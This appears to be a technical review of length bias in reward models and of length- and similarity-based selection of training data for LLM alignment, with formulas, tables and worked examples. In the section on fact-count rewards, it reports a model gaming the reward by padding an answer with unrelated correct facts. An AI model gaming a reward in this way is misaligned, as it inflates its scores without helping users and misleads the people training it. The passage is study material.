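The older DeBERTa model favours padding. It could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long, and its 84% accuracy on padded solutions came from their length. The four newer models penalise padding, and this lowered the accuracy of the Allen Institute's model by 25 points, to close to chance. Fein and colleagues link the reversal to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers.

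A reward model can reasonably prefer a concise correct solution to a padded one, but padding the correct solutions made these models more likely to prefer wrong ones. Some of the drop may be justified, since a fairly small model wrote the padding and could have introduced mistakes. The experiment only lengthened correct solutions, so it doesn't show what happens when one is cut down to just its result.

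For these same four newer models, Lamparth and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt. A near-zero correlation on ordinary answers therefore does not show that a reward model ignores length. The direction of the relationship can also change with the material. Across the mixed prompts in RewardBench 2, all four models tended to give longer responses higher scores, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. However, these figures pool different prompts, some of which may need longer answers.

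The correction works on the reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes a score. The researchers averaged the final-layer activations over padded solutions, subtracted the average over concise ones, and scaled the result to unit length. This gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents verbosity. They then removed that direction from the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of every new response:

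$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The correction recovered much of the lost accuracy for three of the newer models, and a little for the Llama version of Skywork. In a more realistic test, where each reward model picked the best of 64 sampled solutions to each problem, the correction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The flaw that deliberate padding exposes evidently matters much less among ordinary sampled solutions.

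### What a reward model loses without length

If longer answers tend to be more informative, a reward model that ignores length should predict annotators' choices less well. Bu and colleagues found this on the WebGPT data. They trained an ordinary reward model on top of Vicuna-7B, a 2023 language model, and compared it with two methods of removing the influence of length. The first, which Singhal and colleagues had used, balances the training pairs by length. The second, Odin, trains a reward model with two outputs, one tied to length and one kept independent of it, and then discards the length output.

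| | Ordinary | Balanced data | Odin | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Failures where annotators chose the longer answer | 19.5% | 44.3% | 45.1% | 30.5% |
| Failures where annotators chose the shorter answer | 64.2% | 37.2% | 39.1% | 46.6% |

Both methods removed the correlation, lowered accuracy by three to four points, and more than doubled failures on pairs where annotators had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive" and read the failures as a sign that length had a legitimate role there. But they sorted the pairs only by which answer won. Any reward model that stops favouring length will tend to fail more often where the longer answer won and less often where the shorter one did, regardless of what the prompts required. The fall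 in overall accuracy is better evidence because it shows that length helped to predict annotators' choices, though not whether they chose longer answers for their content.

The last column is the method that Bu and colleagues propose. It keeps both outputs and adds a weight that depends only on the prompt:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+w(x)\,l(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the quality score, $l$ is the length score, and $w$ is the model's estimate of how much length should count for prompt $x$. Suppose the longer of two answers has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 0.8, and the shorter has 1.2 and 0.2. The longer answer scores 0.2 lower when $w=0$ and 0.4 higher when $w=1$. A language model trained with PPO against this reward gave answers averaging 228 tokens, compared with 261 under the ordinary reward model. GPT-4o preferred the answers trained with this reward in 37% of comparisons and those trained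 with the ordinary one in 28%.

The method beat both alternatives on every dataset and base model tested, but it did not always beat the ordinary reward model. On StackExchange questions its accuracy was 59.1%, compared with 60.7% for the ordinary model, and with Llama-3-8B as the base it was 63.3%, compared with 64.5%. The idea that the right length depends on the prompt is convincing, but the evidence that a reward model can learn this from preference labels is modest.

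### Counting facts

A more direct way to measure what an answer teaches is to count its facts and check them. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, SAFE. As *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a language model first splits the answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. The model rewrites each fact to make sense on its own and drops any that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, it runs several Google searches and decides whether the results support the fact.

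If an answer makes $T$ claims and the evidence supports $F$ of them, its factual precision is $F/T$. Precision alone rewards saying very little, since an answer that makes only one claim scores 100% if that claim is correct. Wei and colleagues therefore added a form of recall, $F/K$, where $K$ is a target number of facts. With a target of nine, the 40-word rice answer and its padded version both have a recall of one third, and the nine-fact answer has a recall of 1.

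Zhao and colleagues used a method of this kind to produce some of the best evidence that longer answers contain more information. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. Precision fell only from 94.5% to 90.5%. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the longest biographies contained about 4.8 times as many correct facts as the shortest, and 8.6 times as many errors. So asking a capable model to write more about people and things probably does produce more correct information.

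The errors seem to come from the model running out of facts it knows well. GPT-4o's precision was two to three points lower when it wrote 400 words on one part of a person's life than when it divided 400 words between two parts. Neither a planted error in the first sentence nor a longer preceding text made later sentences less accurate.

Length is a worse guide when comparing models. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) compared six models on questions from Wei and colleagues' LongFact prompt set. GPT-4o-mini made 5.2 claims for each fact in a reference list and Qwen2.5-7B made 5.3, but GPT-4o-mini covered 42.6% of the reference facts and Qwen only 34.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims per reference fact, but covered only slightly more of them than GPT-4o-mini, 44.4%, and had the lowest precision of the six. They conclude that longer answers are neither necessary nor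 sufficient for better factuality.

Jafari and colleagues also object to a fixed target $K$. Wei and colleagues set it from the number of claims that a group of models typically make, which says little about how many facts a particular question needs. Jafari and colleagues instead extract reference facts from retrieved documents and have a language model rate each for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. The ratings become a weight $w_k$ for each fact, and recall becomes

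$$\text{weighted recall}=\frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $c_k$ is 1 if the answer covers fact $k$ and 0 otherwise. If four reference facts have weights of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and an answer covers only the first two, plain recall is 50% but weighted recall is 67%. This matters for the rice question, where the danger of leaving rice out is worth more than the name of the bacterium.

Fact counts are comparable only if they were made in the same way. *VeriFact* (2025) gives averages of 18.5, 24.2 and 32.3 facts per response for three extraction methods. *LongRecall* (2025) warns that recall scores become unreliable unless an answer and its reference list are split equally finely. The evidence used to check the facts matters even more. On biographies from the same 183-person benchmark, Jafari and colleagues measured a precision of 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini, while Zhao and colleagues measured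 over 90% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini is a weaker model, but most of the gap probably comes from how the claims were checked. Jafari and colleagues count a claim as supported only if the documents retrieved for the question back it, while Zhao and colleagues run a separate Google search for each claim that Wikipedia does not support.

Fact counting used to be too slow and expensive for large datasets. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE takes 28 minutes and costs about 50 cents per answer when run without parallel processing. Their own method takes seven minutes and costs seven cents, and it agreed with human checkers on 89% of facts, compared with 84% for SAFE. Other methods reduce the number of searches. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact first uses the model's confidence to decide which claims need a search. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025)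 runs many steps of a similar method, VeriScore, in parallel, which reduces the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds. This is fast enough to use during training, although it requires a pool of servers running a 70-billion-parameter model.

Chen and colleagues used the counts as a reward for reinforcement learning:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,B$$

The first term is precision, with one added to avoid division by zero. The second rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each further fact worth less than the one before. $B$ is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The coefficients $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights. They rejected length as a measure of detail because a model can lengthen an answer with false claims. Adding a fourth rice answer, with nine claims of which only three are true, shows the difference:

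| Answer | Words | Claims | Supported | Precision term | Detail term before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| Padded | 160 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| Informative | 160 | 9 | 9 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| Mostly false | 160 | 9 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.39 |

Language models can also learn to raise fact counts without giving better answers. In early experiments by Chen and colleagues, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The term $B$ is meant to discourage this. Rewarding precision alone made answers shorter and less detailed. Training with all three terms lowered the rate of unsupported claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks and raised the number of facts per answer by 23%, without making the answers less helpful overall. Fact counts are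 still of little use for prompts that ask for a poem or code.

Another option is to build training pairs that separate length from content. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* describes generating pairs with similar content but different lengths, like the short and padded rice answers, and pairs with similar lengths but different content, like the padded and informative ones. Reward models trained on these pairs depended less on length, and the language models trained against them wrote more concisely. Chen and colleagues also controlled for length when they selected DPO pairs to compare with their reinforcement learning method. From ten answers to each prompt, they chose the pair that differed most in precision among those whose lengths were within about 10% of each other. Without that limit, the more accurate answer would often have been the shorter one, and DPO would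 have taught the model to write less.

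## Choosing training data by length

Even if a token count is too crude to judge a single answer, it may still help to choose a training set, because selection only has to improve the data on average. Some of the clearest evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, where each prompt has a single response to imitate. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained on only the 1,000 examples with the longest responses in a dataset and got better models than more careful selection had produced.

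### The 1,000 longest responses

The main source was Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses from text-davinci-003. The researchers compared the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses to two other sets of the same size. The first, LIMA, has 750 examples that people picked from online forums and guides and 250 that people wrote. For the second, AlpaGasus, GPT-3.5-Turbo had graded every Alpaca example from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the 1,000 with the highest grades. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each set, and GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 1,030 new instructions. The model trained on the longest Alpaca responses beat the LIMA model in 46.3% of comparisons, lost in 28.3% and tied in the rest.

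Selecting by length and by GPT-3.5-Turbo grade produced almost entirely different sets of examples. Most of the 1,000 longest responses had a grade of 3.5, below the 4.5 that the original AlpaGasus required.

The researchers also compared the longest responses with 1,000 random ones and with the 1,000 shortest. They repeated this on Evol-Instruct, a set of 70,000 more complex instructions, and on Open-Hermes, which has about a million. Google's PaLM-2 judged the direct comparisons.

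| | Alpaca | Evol-Instruct | Open-Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest against random: wins / losses | 72.1% / 9.9% | 39.7% / 31.2% | 84.3% / 5.3% |
| Longest against shortest: wins / losses | 97.0% / 0.4% | 93.4% / 1.7% | 95.9% / 0.6% |
| MT-Bench score, longest | 3.96 | 4.27 | 4.18 |
| MT-Bench score, random | 3.74 | 4.03 | 4.06 |
| MT-Bench score, shortest | 1.78 | 2.34 | 1.46 |

Compared with training on random responses, training on the longest ones raised MT-Bench scores by only 0.12 to 0.24 points out of 10, while training on the shortest lowered them by 1.7 to 2.6. Much of the benefit of selecting by length may therefore come from leaving out very short responses.

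Long training responses also teach a model to write long answers, so the judges' preference for length could explain some of the wins. It probably does not explain the win over LIMA, whose training responses are more than twice as long as the longest Alpaca ones, because the two models' answers were similar in length. To compare with the full Alpaca set, the researchers used Mistral-7B and asked the model trained on the full set for extra paragraphs until its answers averaged 197 tokens. The model trained on the longest responses averaged 184 tokens and still won. However, asking for extra paragraphs can produce padding, which weakens this check. In a human study with 425 judgements, people told to ignore length preferred the longest-response model to the full-set model 71.0% of the time.

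The gains were smaller on standard benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where the opponent is GPT-4 Turbo, the model trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses had a win rate of 3.16%, compared with 2.74% for models trained on LIMA or the full Alpaca set. With Evol-Instruct, training on the examples GPT-3.5-Turbo graded highest worked slightly better than training on the longest ones, at 4.32% against 4.09%. Rewriting the selected responses helped much more. GPT-3.5-Turbo criticised each of the 1,000 Alpaca responses and wrote an improved version, which raised the win rate from 3.16% to 6.00% even though the trained model's answers became slightly shorter.

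Zhao and colleagues suggest that long responses contain more to learn and are harder to memorise. Memorisation is a real risk because the model was trained on the same 1,000 examples 15 times. They show that the training loss, as a fraction of its starting value, fell more slowly on the longest responses than on random or short ones, which is consistent with their explanation but does not establish it. The longest set also contains far more text than a random set with the same number of examples, so any advantage could come from the extra tokens rather than from long responses themselves. They accept that length alone is not enough, since LIMA's responses were longer but produced a worse model.

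Other experiments on single responses had similar results. *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) found that selecting long responses worked better than selecting at random or for quality or diversity, and suggested that this is because detailed answers resemble human ones. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) grouped examples into clusters and selected by token count within each cluster, which keeps a range of topics. Llama 3 models trained on the selected part of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, averaged 55.51 across benchmarks, compared with 54.58 for models trained on the whole collection.

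### The longest preference pairs

In preference data, the long response may be the rejected one, which DPO makes less likely, so a finding about imitation may not hold for preference pairs. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) tested whether it does in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, while evaluating their own selection method.

Their method uses an existing DPO-trained model and its checkpoint from before DPO. For each preference pair, they compute the implicit reward margin between the chosen and rejected responses, which they call the reward gap. For example, if DPO raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 3 and that of the rejected one by 2, then with $\beta=0.1$ the gap is $0.1 \times (3-2) = 0.1$. They then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. Scoring a pair takes four forward passes and no gradients.

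The justification comes from the factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ in the DPO gradient, which is larger for pairs with small margins. If the existing model barely separates two responses, training on the pair should still be useful. This argument has two weaknesses. First, the weight in the gradient depends on the model in training, for which every margin starts at zero, so another model's gap is only a prediction of which pairs will stay difficult. Second, the argument assumes that gaps are positive, but the method ranks negative gaps first, where the existing model favours the rejected response. Some of these pairs will be hard examples with correct labels, and others may have the wrong label.

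The forecast seems to transfer between models. Qi and colleagues computed gaps with models from three families, and the resulting reward models scored between 74.9% and 75.9% on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

The test of length used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model trained on subsets of Skywork-Reward-Preference, a dataset of 77,000 pairs. Each selection rule kept 10% of the pairs.

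| Training pairs | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full dataset | 78.12% |
| Smallest reward gap | 75.88% |
| Smallest reward gap per token | 74.16% |
| Selective DPO | 73.06% |
| Longest pairs | 73.02% |
| Random | 71.89% |

Selecting the longest pairs beat random selection by 1.1 points, and selecting by reward gap beat it by 4.0. Length is therefore a weak but possibly useful signal here, although each result is a single score and a one-point difference could be partly chance. The longest pairs did about as well as Selective DPO, which needs far more compute because it trains extra models to find pairs with low loss. Qi and colleagues did not test the longest pairs in DPO training, where selecting by reward gap beat random selection by 0.9 to 1.3 points in length-controlled win rate on four datasets.

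The reward model trained on small-gap pairs did poorly on the reasoning part of RewardBench, scoring 61.4%, compared with 63.4% for random pairs and 83.5% for the full dataset. Its advantage in the overall score came from chat and safety questions.

The reward gap is a sum over tokens, so Qi and colleagues checked whether length was driving it. They divided each response's implicit reward by its token count before taking the difference:

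$$\Delta r_{\text{norm}}=\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

This lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. They attribute the drop to the division letting in short responses with a few extreme tokens, from which a model learns little. The original rule does favour long pairs. Its chosen responses averaged 2,198 tokens, compared with 2,057 in the full dataset, and its rejected ones 2,506, compared with 2,337. A sum should have this effect, because a long response has more tokens that can add up to a large negative gap. But a 7% increase in length is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because selecting purely by length did much worse.

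A small gap does not always mean a pair is good for training, and it matters which gap a method uses. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) scored many responses to each prompt with a separate reward model and built pairs from them. Training on pairs in which the chosen response scored two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one scored one above gave a length-controlled win rate of 34.63%, significantly lower than training on pairs with larger differences. Two responses that a reward model scores nearly equally may be equally good. The reward gap of Qi and colleagues instead measures how far an earlier round of DPO moved a model towards the chosen response.

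### Length difference as a warning sign

The total length of a pair is separate from the difference in length between its two responses. Two responses of 2,000 tokens each make a long pair with no difference in length. Kim and colleagues use the difference as a reason to reject pairs in BALIGN, a selection method from August 2026 meant to teach preferences without damaging a model's general abilities.

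The case against large differences starts from the two-part margin given earlier, which takes only a few lines to derive. Leave out the constant $\beta$. The log-ratio of a whole response is its average log-ratio per token times its number of tokens, so

$$m=|y_w|\,\bar r_w-|y_l|\,\bar r_l$$

The two lengths can be written as the mean length plus or minus half the difference:

$$|y_w|=\bar\ell+\tfrac12\Delta\ell,\qquad |y_l|=\bar\ell-\tfrac12\Delta\ell$$

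Substituting these and collecting terms gives

$$m=\tfrac12(\bar r_w+\bar r_l)\,\Delta\ell+(\bar r_w-\bar r_l)\,\bar\ell=\bar r\,\Delta\ell+(\bar r_w-\bar r_l)\,\bar\ell$$

If the chosen response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and both have a log-ratio of 0.02 per token, then the margin is $0.02\times(300-100)=4$, and all of it comes from the difference in length.

Length can even hide a preference for the rejected response. Suppose the lengths are the same as before, but the chosen response has a log-ratio of 0.015 per token and the rejected one 0.025. Training has then favoured the rejected response per token, and the second term is $-0.01\times200=-2$. The length term is still 4, so the total margin is 2. DPO therefore treats the pair as correctly ordered and reduces its weight.

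Kim and colleagues also argue that a large difference in length inflates the gradient and moves the parameters further than the preference requires, which causes forgetting. The algebra does not quite prove this, so the case for choosing data by length difference has to rest on experiments. A pair with responses of 300 and 100 tokens has the same total length as a pair with two responses of 200 tokens, so a gradient that grows with total length would not be larger for the uneven pair.

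BALIGN adds up three risk scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and keeps the pairs with the lowest totals. The first is based on length difference. The second is based on the reference margin, the difference between the two responses' average log-probability per token under the starting model:

$$\Delta p_{\text{ref}}=\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

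A large positive value means the starting model already favours the chosen response, so training on the pair adds little. A large negative value means training has to reverse a strong existing tendency. For Llama, positive values count three times as heavily as negative ones.

The last score measures word overlap with TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word appears in it and gives less weight to words that are common across texts. Kim and colleagues compute the average cosine similarity between the combined prompt and chosen response and examples from tests of general ability. They treat high overlap as a risk, on the theory that training on familiar vocabulary interferes with the model's existing knowledge, while distinctive vocabulary leaves more room to learn the preference.

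The comparison of fifths described earlier covered all three scores and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the loss in average score on five tests of general ability, then the gain in preference accuracy, both in percentage points.

| Fifth of the data | Reference margin | Length difference | Word overlap |
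|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.95 / 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 / 3.46 | 0.82 / 2.95 | 1.43 / 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 / 4.02 | 1.77 / 2.26 | 0.73 / 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 / 3.33 | 1.35 / 3.20 | 0.84 / 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 / 1.75 | 2.19 / 3.12 | 0.85 / 1.67 |

Forgetting generally rises with length difference, though the third fifth caused more of it than the fourth. The reference margin predicts forgetting better. Forgetting increases with each fifth and is by far the worst in the last, where the model also learned less. Word overlap hardly predicts forgetting, which is odd given the theory behind it, but high overlap is associated with smaller gains in preference accuracy.

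For the main comparison, each method selected 5% of the data, or a little over 2,000 pairs. The figures are again the loss in general ability and the gain in preference accuracy.

| | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 5.35 / 3.76 | 5.42 / 8.67 | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.49 / 8.06 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 / 3.16 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.70 / 3.46 |
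| Selective DPO 5% | 5.18 / 5.64 | 5.41 / 10.53 | 2.19 / 3.37 | 3.42 / 8.91 |
| BALIGN 5% | 0.86 / 4.61 | 0.93 / 10.82 | 0.38 / 3.39 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

Training on the pairs BALIGN selected led to the least forgetting in every column and slightly more learning than training on the full dataset. Most of the reduction in forgetting comes from training on fewer pairs, as the random row shows. More impressively, BALIGN's selection led to much more learning than random selection, with less forgetting.

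Length accounts for only part of the gain in preference accuracy. On Llama's helpfulness data, removing the length score lowered the gain from 4.61 points to 4.31, while removing word overlap lowered it to 2.39. Kim and colleagues also report that forgetting became worse without the length score, as the theory predicts.

The accuracy measure is also affected by length. It counts a test pair as correct if the model gives the chosen response a higher total log-probability than the rejected one. Each extra token normally lowers that total, so the measure tends to favour the shorter response regardless of quality. Having a judge compare the answers the models generate would help show whether the gains hold up.

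### Hidden selection for long reasoning steps

A score that is divided by length to remove the effect of length can still depend on how the text is split into steps. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) found such an effect in supervised fine-tuning data for reasoning models. Each example in this data contains a long chain of reasoning followed by an answer, often totaling many thousands of tokens.

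A common way to choose among several solutions to a problem is to keep the ones to which the model in training already assigns high probability, on the theory that they suit it best. The score is the average log-probability per token,

$$s=\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\log P_\theta(o_t\mid o_{<t},q)$$

where $q$ is the problem and $o$ the solution. Wang and colleagues collected 20 solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems, five from each of four models, and used this score and three similar ones to select five per problem. Every score favoured solutions with long steps, where a step is roughly a sentence.

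The cause is the first token of each step. A solution can continue in many ways at that point, so the model usually gives the first token a low probability, and the rest of the step is easier to predict. In one example, an eight-token step beginning "But again" had an average log-probability of −2.15. A 67-token step with the same opening averaged −0.41, because the improbable opening was a much smaller share of its tokens.

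A little algebra shows the size of the effect. If $Z$ is the number of steps divided by the number of tokens, and $s_{\text{first}}$ and $s_{\text{rest}}$ are the average log-probabilities of first tokens and of all other tokens, then

$$s=Z\,s_{\text{first}}+(1-Z)\,s_{\text{rest}}$$

Suppose the first tokens of steps average −5.3 and other tokens average −0.3. A solution with 10-token steps has $Z=0.1$ and scores −0.8, while one with 50-token steps has $Z=0.02$ and scores −0.4. The second solution scores higher even though neither its first tokens nor its other tokens are easier to predict.

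The selected solutions had longer steps but were shorter overall, averaging about 9,800 tokens, compared with about 15,400 for the others. Within each source model's solutions, average log-probability rose with total length, so on its own it would have favored longer solutions, but the preference for long steps outweighed that tendency.

The simplest correction, ASLEC-DROP, leaves out the first token of every step and selects on $s_{\text{rest}}$. But the first token may contain useful information about how well a solution suits the model. A second version, ASLEC-CASL, keeps it and uses linear regression to estimate how the score depends on $Z$:

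$$s\approx\beta_1 s_{\text{first}}+\beta_2 s_{\text{rest}}+\gamma Z$$

It then selects on $s-\gamma Z$. The estimate of $\gamma$ across all the solutions was −0.68, so the correction adds $0.68Z$ to each score. A solution with 10-token steps rises from −0.43 to about −0.36, overtaking one with 50-token steps, which rises only from −0.40 to about −0.39.

Each model is Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 4,000 solutions chosen by a different method. AIME 2025 is a competition with 30 problems, and each model attempted them four times. MATH500 is a set of 500 easier problems. The "local" log-probability of a step is its log-probability given only the problem and a few preceding steps.

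| Selection rule | AIME 2025 accuracy | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average log-probability | 15.8% | 59.4% |
| Highest local log-probability | 20.8% | 71.6% |
| Shortest solutions | 20.8% | 71.2% |
| Random | 24.2% | 73.2% |
| Longest solutions | 26.7% | 77.8% |
| ASLEC-DROP | 28.3% | 77.8% |
| ASLEC-CASL | 30.8% | 80.0% |

Both uncorrected scores did worse than random selection, so their hidden preference for long steps did harm. Selecting the longest solutions worked almost as well as ASLEC-DROP. On AIME, it produced two fewer correct attempts out of 120 than ASLEC-DROP and five fewer than ASLEC-CASL. Wang and colleagues suggest that long solutions help because they tend to come from harder problems, though they also contain more redundant steps.

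Of the four models that wrote the solutions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote the longest steps, and its solutions had consistently higher log-probabilities. Selection by uncorrected scores therefore drew heavily on that model, while selection by corrected scores drew more evenly on all four. Some of the improvement may come from this greater variety or from the quality of the other models' reasoning. Repeating the test on solutions from only one model would show how much of the gain comes from correcting for step length.

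## Semantic similarity as a measure of what responses teach

Token counts ignore meaning, so embeddings might be a better measure of response quality. Researchers have applied them to preference data in two opposite ways. One compares each response with an answer from a trusted source and treats high similarity as a sign of quality. The other compares several responses to the same prompt and treats high similarity as a mark against the prompt, on the theory that a model that gives similar answers each time can already handle the question and has little left to learn from it. BPO tests a score of the second kind.

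Suppose a model answers the rice question five times and always advises refrigerating the rice within two hours. If the trusted answer gives the same advice, the first method rates all five responses highly, while the second drops the prompt. Both could be right, because the first method rates responses and the second rates prompts. But the second method assumes that the shared answer is correct. If the model instead answered all five times that rice is safe to leave out overnight, the responses would be just as similar, and the second method would drop a prompt from which the model could still learn a lot.

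### Similarity to a GPT-4o answer

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Cartography for Large Language Model Alignment*, developed the first method into a tool called the Alignment Data Map. They used UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt, written by models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each prompt, and an embedding model turned all five texts into vectors. If $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the embedding of response $i$ and $\mathbf{e}^*$ that of the reference, each prompt gets a position on the map from the mean and the spread of its similarities:

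$$s_i=\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}^*),\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\mu)^2}$$

Similarities of 0.92, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.86 give a mean of 0.88 and a spread of 0.02, while 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.35 give a mean of 0.70 and a spread of 0.24. (The paper calls $\sigma$ the variance, although its formula is for the standard deviation. Both put the prompts in the same order.)

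The High Variance region contains the one-third of prompts with the largest spread. The researchers split the remaining prompts in half by mean similarity into High Average and Low Average. This sorting needs no preference labels, so a developer could choose prompts this way before paying annotators.

They trained two models on each region with both DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and doesn't use a frozen copy of the model. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers with GPT-3.5-Turbo's on MT-Bench and on a set of Evol-Instruct prompts. The table gives the average of the two win rates.

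| Training data | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, SimPO | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 19.0% | 19.0% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Random third | 46.3% | 19.0% | 45.0% | 31.7% |
| Low Average | 47.8% | 17.9% | 42.2% | 31.7% |
| High Variance | 36.2% | 19.9% | 39.4% | 28.1% |
| High Average | 48.5% | 36.3% | 45.2% | 49.4% |
| Full dataset | 49.6% | 31.1% | 47.8% | 46.1% |

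Lee and colleagues conclude that the High Average third matches or beats the full dataset, but the advantage appears only with SimPO. With DPO, the High Average models did slightly worse than the full-data models. They did about as well as models trained on a random third, allowing for a sampling error of about four points on MT-Bench's 160 comparisons. With SimPO, the High Average models beat the random ones by more than 17 points. However, SimPO on a random third left Mistral no better than before training, so part of the gap may come from SimPO settings that work badly on small random samples.

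The High Variance region did worst in three of the four columns. Lee and colleagues suggest its pairs were too easy, because the models already ordered most of them correctly at the start of SimPO training and the models' accuracy on them hardly changed. High Average pairs began with small margins that grew during training. Response quality may also explain the difference, since a high mean implies that both responses in a pair are fairly good, and Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters most.

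The method also depends heavily on one family of models. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers and judged the trained models, and GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's labels. Training on responses that resemble GPT-4o's could make a model write more like GPT-4o, and GPT-4o may then rate that model's responses higher because of the resemblance. When GPT-4o's reference answer is wrong, a correct response gets a low score. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the lengths of the response and the reference answer may affect their similarity.

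They also used the map to look for labelling mistakes. One prompt asked for a short factual answer, which was "LaVern Baker". GPT-4 gave 2.75 out of 5 to the response with exactly that name, and 3.25 to one that named Cher and went on to answer a different question. The mistake was visible in the responses' similarities to the reference, which were 1.0 for the correct one and 0.22 for the other. This is the easiest case for the method, because there is only one right answer and it is two words long.

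The evidence that similarity generally agrees with labels is weaker. For each prompt, Lee and colleagues measure agreement as the cosine between the four responses' similarities and GPT-4's four grades, and they report very high agreement for over 87% of prompts. But the cosine between two lists of positive numbers is usually high whatever their order. For example, similarities of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86 and grades of 4.5, 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0 rank the responses in opposite orders, yet their cosine is 0.98. When the researchers used similarity to relabel the 1% of prompts with the lowest agreement, win rates rose in three comparisons and fell in one, by at most 3.2 points.

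### Similarity to the prompt

A response can also be compared with its prompt, so that no reference answer is needed. Oprea and Bâra (2026) did this in *Preference learning in shades of gray* for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 169,000 pairs. Chosen and rejected responses had almost identical distributions of similarity to the prompt, both peaking at about 0.75 to 0.85. Longer responses tended to be slightly more similar to the prompt, but with a lot of scatter.

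A fixed similarity threshold would therefore do little to separate good responses from bad ones in this dataset. Similarity could still help to order the two responses in a pair. If every chosen response were 0.01 more similar to the prompt than its rejected partner, the two distributions would look the same, but similarity would order every pair correctly. Oprea and Bâra found some sign that similarity carries useful information. Adding it as an input to a reward model raised accuracy on pairs from 72% to 77%, compared with 75% for length and 78% for a toxicity score. They attribute this to interactions between similarity and the text, but they give no error estimates.

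The similarity scores may also be too high. Oprea and Bâra report mean lengths of 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones, which look like the lengths of whole dialogues. HH-RLHF stores each response with the conversation before it, and the two conversations in a pair usually differ only in the last reply. If the similarity scores were also computed on whole dialogues, the shared text would raise both scores and hide differences between the replies.

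### What an embedding can miss

A text's topic and vocabulary strongly affect its embedding. "Refrigerate the rice within two hours" and "Refrigerate the rice within twelve hours" share their topic and all but one of their words, so an embedding model is likely to place them close together, although the second is dangerous advice. It is also likely to place "It is safe to reheat" close to "It is not safe to reheat", although they contradict each other. "No, put it in the fridge" and "Bacterial spores survive boiling and multiply at room temperature" both correctly answer the original question, but may be much further apart because they share hardly any words.

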